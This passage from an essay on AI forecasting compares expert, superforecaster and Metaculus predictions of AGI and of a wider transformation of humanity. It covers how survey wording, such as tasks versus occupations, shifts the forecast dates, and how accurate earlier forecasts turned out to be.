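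In another question, the Institute had earlier asked what share of panelists would choose "slow", "moderate" or "rapid" as the best description of progress by 2030. Readers pointed out that such a share is not a probability, and the Institute revised its report, according to the discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*. Someone who is sure that 30 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid" may think it almost impossible that a majority will. The AGI question avoids this mistake because forecasters give the probability of a majority directly.

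### How much AI will matter by 2040

In the same survey, the Institute asked a question much closer to transformation, using a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver that ranks technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, electricity at level 8, agriculture at level 9 and the rise of humans at level 10. On average, experts gave a 35 per cent chance that AI would reach level 8 by 2040, 24 per cent for level 9 and 11 per cent for level 10. Superforecasters gave 34, 23 and 8.5 per cent.

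Agriculture eventually let the population grow more than a thousandfold, but farmers had much the same minds and lifespans as hunters. Level 10 is therefore the better match for a posthuman condition, and experts give it about an 11 per cent chance within fourteen years. Some of that probability may be for disasters, because the scale measures the size of an effect and not whether people survive it.

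Experts gave levels 9 and 10 together a 35 per cent chance by 2040, although their median answers imply only about a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039. They may think AI can matter as much as farming without meeting the Institute's demanding definition of AGI. Part of the difference could come from comparing averages with medians. If nine people say 10 per cent and one says 90, the median is 10 but the average is 18.

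### From AGI to a transformed humanity

A system could meet the Institute's definition of AGI without changing anyone's lifespan or mind. It might be useless at physical work, and employers might seldom use it if it cost five times as much as a person. To estimate the chance of transformation from a forecast of AGI, we also need to know how likely AGI is to lead to transformation, and how likely transformation is without AGI.

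In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2025, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*) asked survey respondents to suppose that machines could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of that point, and a 75 per cent chance that they would within thirty.

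The researchers who answered the 2016 survey in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) also doubted that there would be a sudden jump. They gave a median probability of 10 per cent that AI would be vastly better than people at all tasks two years after first matching them, and 20 per cent that technological progress would be explosive in those two years. Erdil and Besiroglu's "about even" odds of explosive economic growth this century were the judgement of only two economists.

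We can combine some of these figures to get a very rough idea of the result. Take the 80 per cent chance of AGI before 2100 and the 75 per cent chance of superintelligence within thirty years of it. Suppose, as an invented figure, that there is an 80 per cent chance that people would survive superintelligence and that it would transform their lives. The chance of transformation by this route by 2130 is then:

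0.80 × 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.48

The 48 per cent is only an illustration, because the first two numbers come from different groups with different definitions. It also leaves out other routes to transformation, such as a treatment for ageing that biologists develop without AGI. Still, someone can think without contradiction that AGI is very likely and that transformation is about as likely as not.

In the most recent survey by AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The average answer was about 18 per cent. These figures cannot simply be subtracted from the chance of transformation, because people who had lost power might still live for centuries.

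In 2000, the biologist Steven Austad bet the demographer Jay Olshansky that someone already alive would reach the age of 150. They staked equal sums, so the bet shows only that two experts disagreed. Even if one person did reach 150, that would be far from an average lifespan of 500 years.

### All tasks and all occupations

AI Impacts published that survey in September 2026, but the researchers had answered it in December 2024. The Hungarian news site Portfolio gives the details in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at leading AI venues in 2023, received 2,052 replies and analysed 1,580 of them. It asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and in the combined answers the chance reached 50% in 2042. When it asked instead about automating every occupation, the chance reached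 50% in 2098.

In all four surveys, the second date has been much later than the first. It should not be later, because an occupation consists of tasks, and if machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can do every occupation too.

| Year of survey | Even chance for all tasks | Even chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
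| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Between 2016 and 2024, the forecast date for automating all tasks moved 19 years closer. Asking forecasters about "occupations" instead of "tasks" makes the date later by almost three times that amount.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes the later date partly to the time that businesses need to adopt the technology. However, AI Impacts told respondents to both questions to think about what would be feasible, not what would be adopted. The gap may be better explained by the examples people had in mind. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), respondents to the occupations question first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and AI researcher, and then tried to think of one that would be among the last to be automated, which would have drawn their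 attention to the hardest cases. Different people answered the two questions, so few had a chance to notice the conflict. The researchers behind the survey say they do not know why the gap is so large.

In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the gap the weirdest part of the 2023 results. He asked whether researchers really expected AI to do everything better than people and then leave the world more or less normal for generations. Few probably expect this. It is more likely that many have no settled view of the later part of the century and answer whichever question they are given.

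Headlines usually give only the earlier date. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, called her own 2059 figure biased in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) because it left out the answers about occupations. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends combining both sets of answers and giving a range. By that method, researchers gave a 20 per cent chance that full automation would be feasible by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

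Smaller changes in wording also affect forecasts. AI Impacts asks some people for the year by which an event has a 50 per cent chance of happening, and others for its probability by a given year. The second group tends to give answers that imply later dates. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, researchers gave similar chances of extinction when it phrased that question in different ways.

Like Müller and Bostrom, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that scientific work would continue without major disruption. The dates respondents gave therefore do not account for most of what Chalmers calls defeaters, such as a nuclear war or a worldwide ban. The Forecasting Research Institute made no such assumption, so its 80 per cent should already allow for them.

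### Who gives the numbers

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, expect AGI much sooner. In July 2026, their forecasts were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", with more than 1,700 forecasters on each question. The second system must pass several tests, including a long conversation with judges and the assembly of a model car. These tests require some physical skill, which the Forecasting Research Institute's definition does not, but they do not require the system to outperform professionals in every office job. Much of the difference between 2032 and 2050 may come from these definitions, and some from who chooses to forecast on Metaculus.

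Forecasts also vary with the forecaster's employer. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. The researchers agreed that AI might come to improve itself repeatedly but disagreed about when, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, found that 91 per cent of the company's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39 per cent of American adults. The staff know more about unreleased systems, but they also chose to work at the company and have a financial interest in its success. The AI Impacts survey probably includes few people from the leading companies, because those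 companies now publish less at the venues it draws on.

The most confident forecasts come from individuals. Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of the *AI 2027* scenario, wrote in autumn 2026 that "it seems like the intelligence explosion will be happening in 2027 after all" (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). The most influential new evidence was a report of 5 November in which METR concluded that AI development at Anthropic was very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Anthropic had redacted the most important data, so outsiders cannot check how well the data support that conclusion.

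### How earlier forecasts turned out

Good's ultraintelligent machine did not appear in the twentieth century. Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, which was capable but not superhumanly intelligent. His wider range runs until 2030, so that prediction may still prove right. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon was further off. In 1965, the year of Good's paper, he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man could do. He had also predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. A computer did beat the champion, but forty years after the prediction.

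Recent panels have more often underestimated progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2 per cent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it about 9 per cent. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that score in July 2025.

The 2026 panel may have been too cautious as well. The Institute asked the panel to predict the length of software tasks that AI would be able to complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year. The best result when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, so AI had nearly reached both medians with more than seven months of the year left. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts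 and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* had already warned that the median expert seemed to be substantially underestimating progress on such tests.

Not all forecasters underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group whose median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. Half of that group expected machines to match people at all tasks by 2030. Their accuracy is some reason to take their longer-term forecasts seriously, but someone who predicts test scores well can still misjudge what follows from them. The 2026 data on companies' earnings and software releases show that little of a gain in ability may reach the economy at first.

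### What an 80 per cent chance means here

When a weather forecaster says there is an 80 per cent chance of rain, we can check whether it rains on about 80 per cent of such days. Nobody can do this for the transformation of humanity, which has never happened and may happen only once. Superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on questions whose answers were known within a year or so, which is weak evidence that they are good at predicting the 2090s. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* compares five groups of forecasters and finds that none seems especially reliable about AGI. All five have brought their dates forward in recent years, but they read the same news, so their agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than five independent findings would be.

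Even if AGI arrived before 2100, we would learn little about who had judged the odds best. Suppose one person gives it a 95 per cent chance of arriving by then and another gives it 60 per cent. If it arrives, the evidence favours the first person by only 95 to 60, or about 1.6 to 1. If it does not, the evidence favours the second by 40 to 5, or 8 to 1. Someone who claims near-certainty gains little credibility by being right and loses a lot by being wrong, so they need much better evidence than someone who says "probably".

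The surveys are better evidence of informed opinion. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. In 2026, the median expert gave a one-in-five chance that the panel would not recognise AGI this century.
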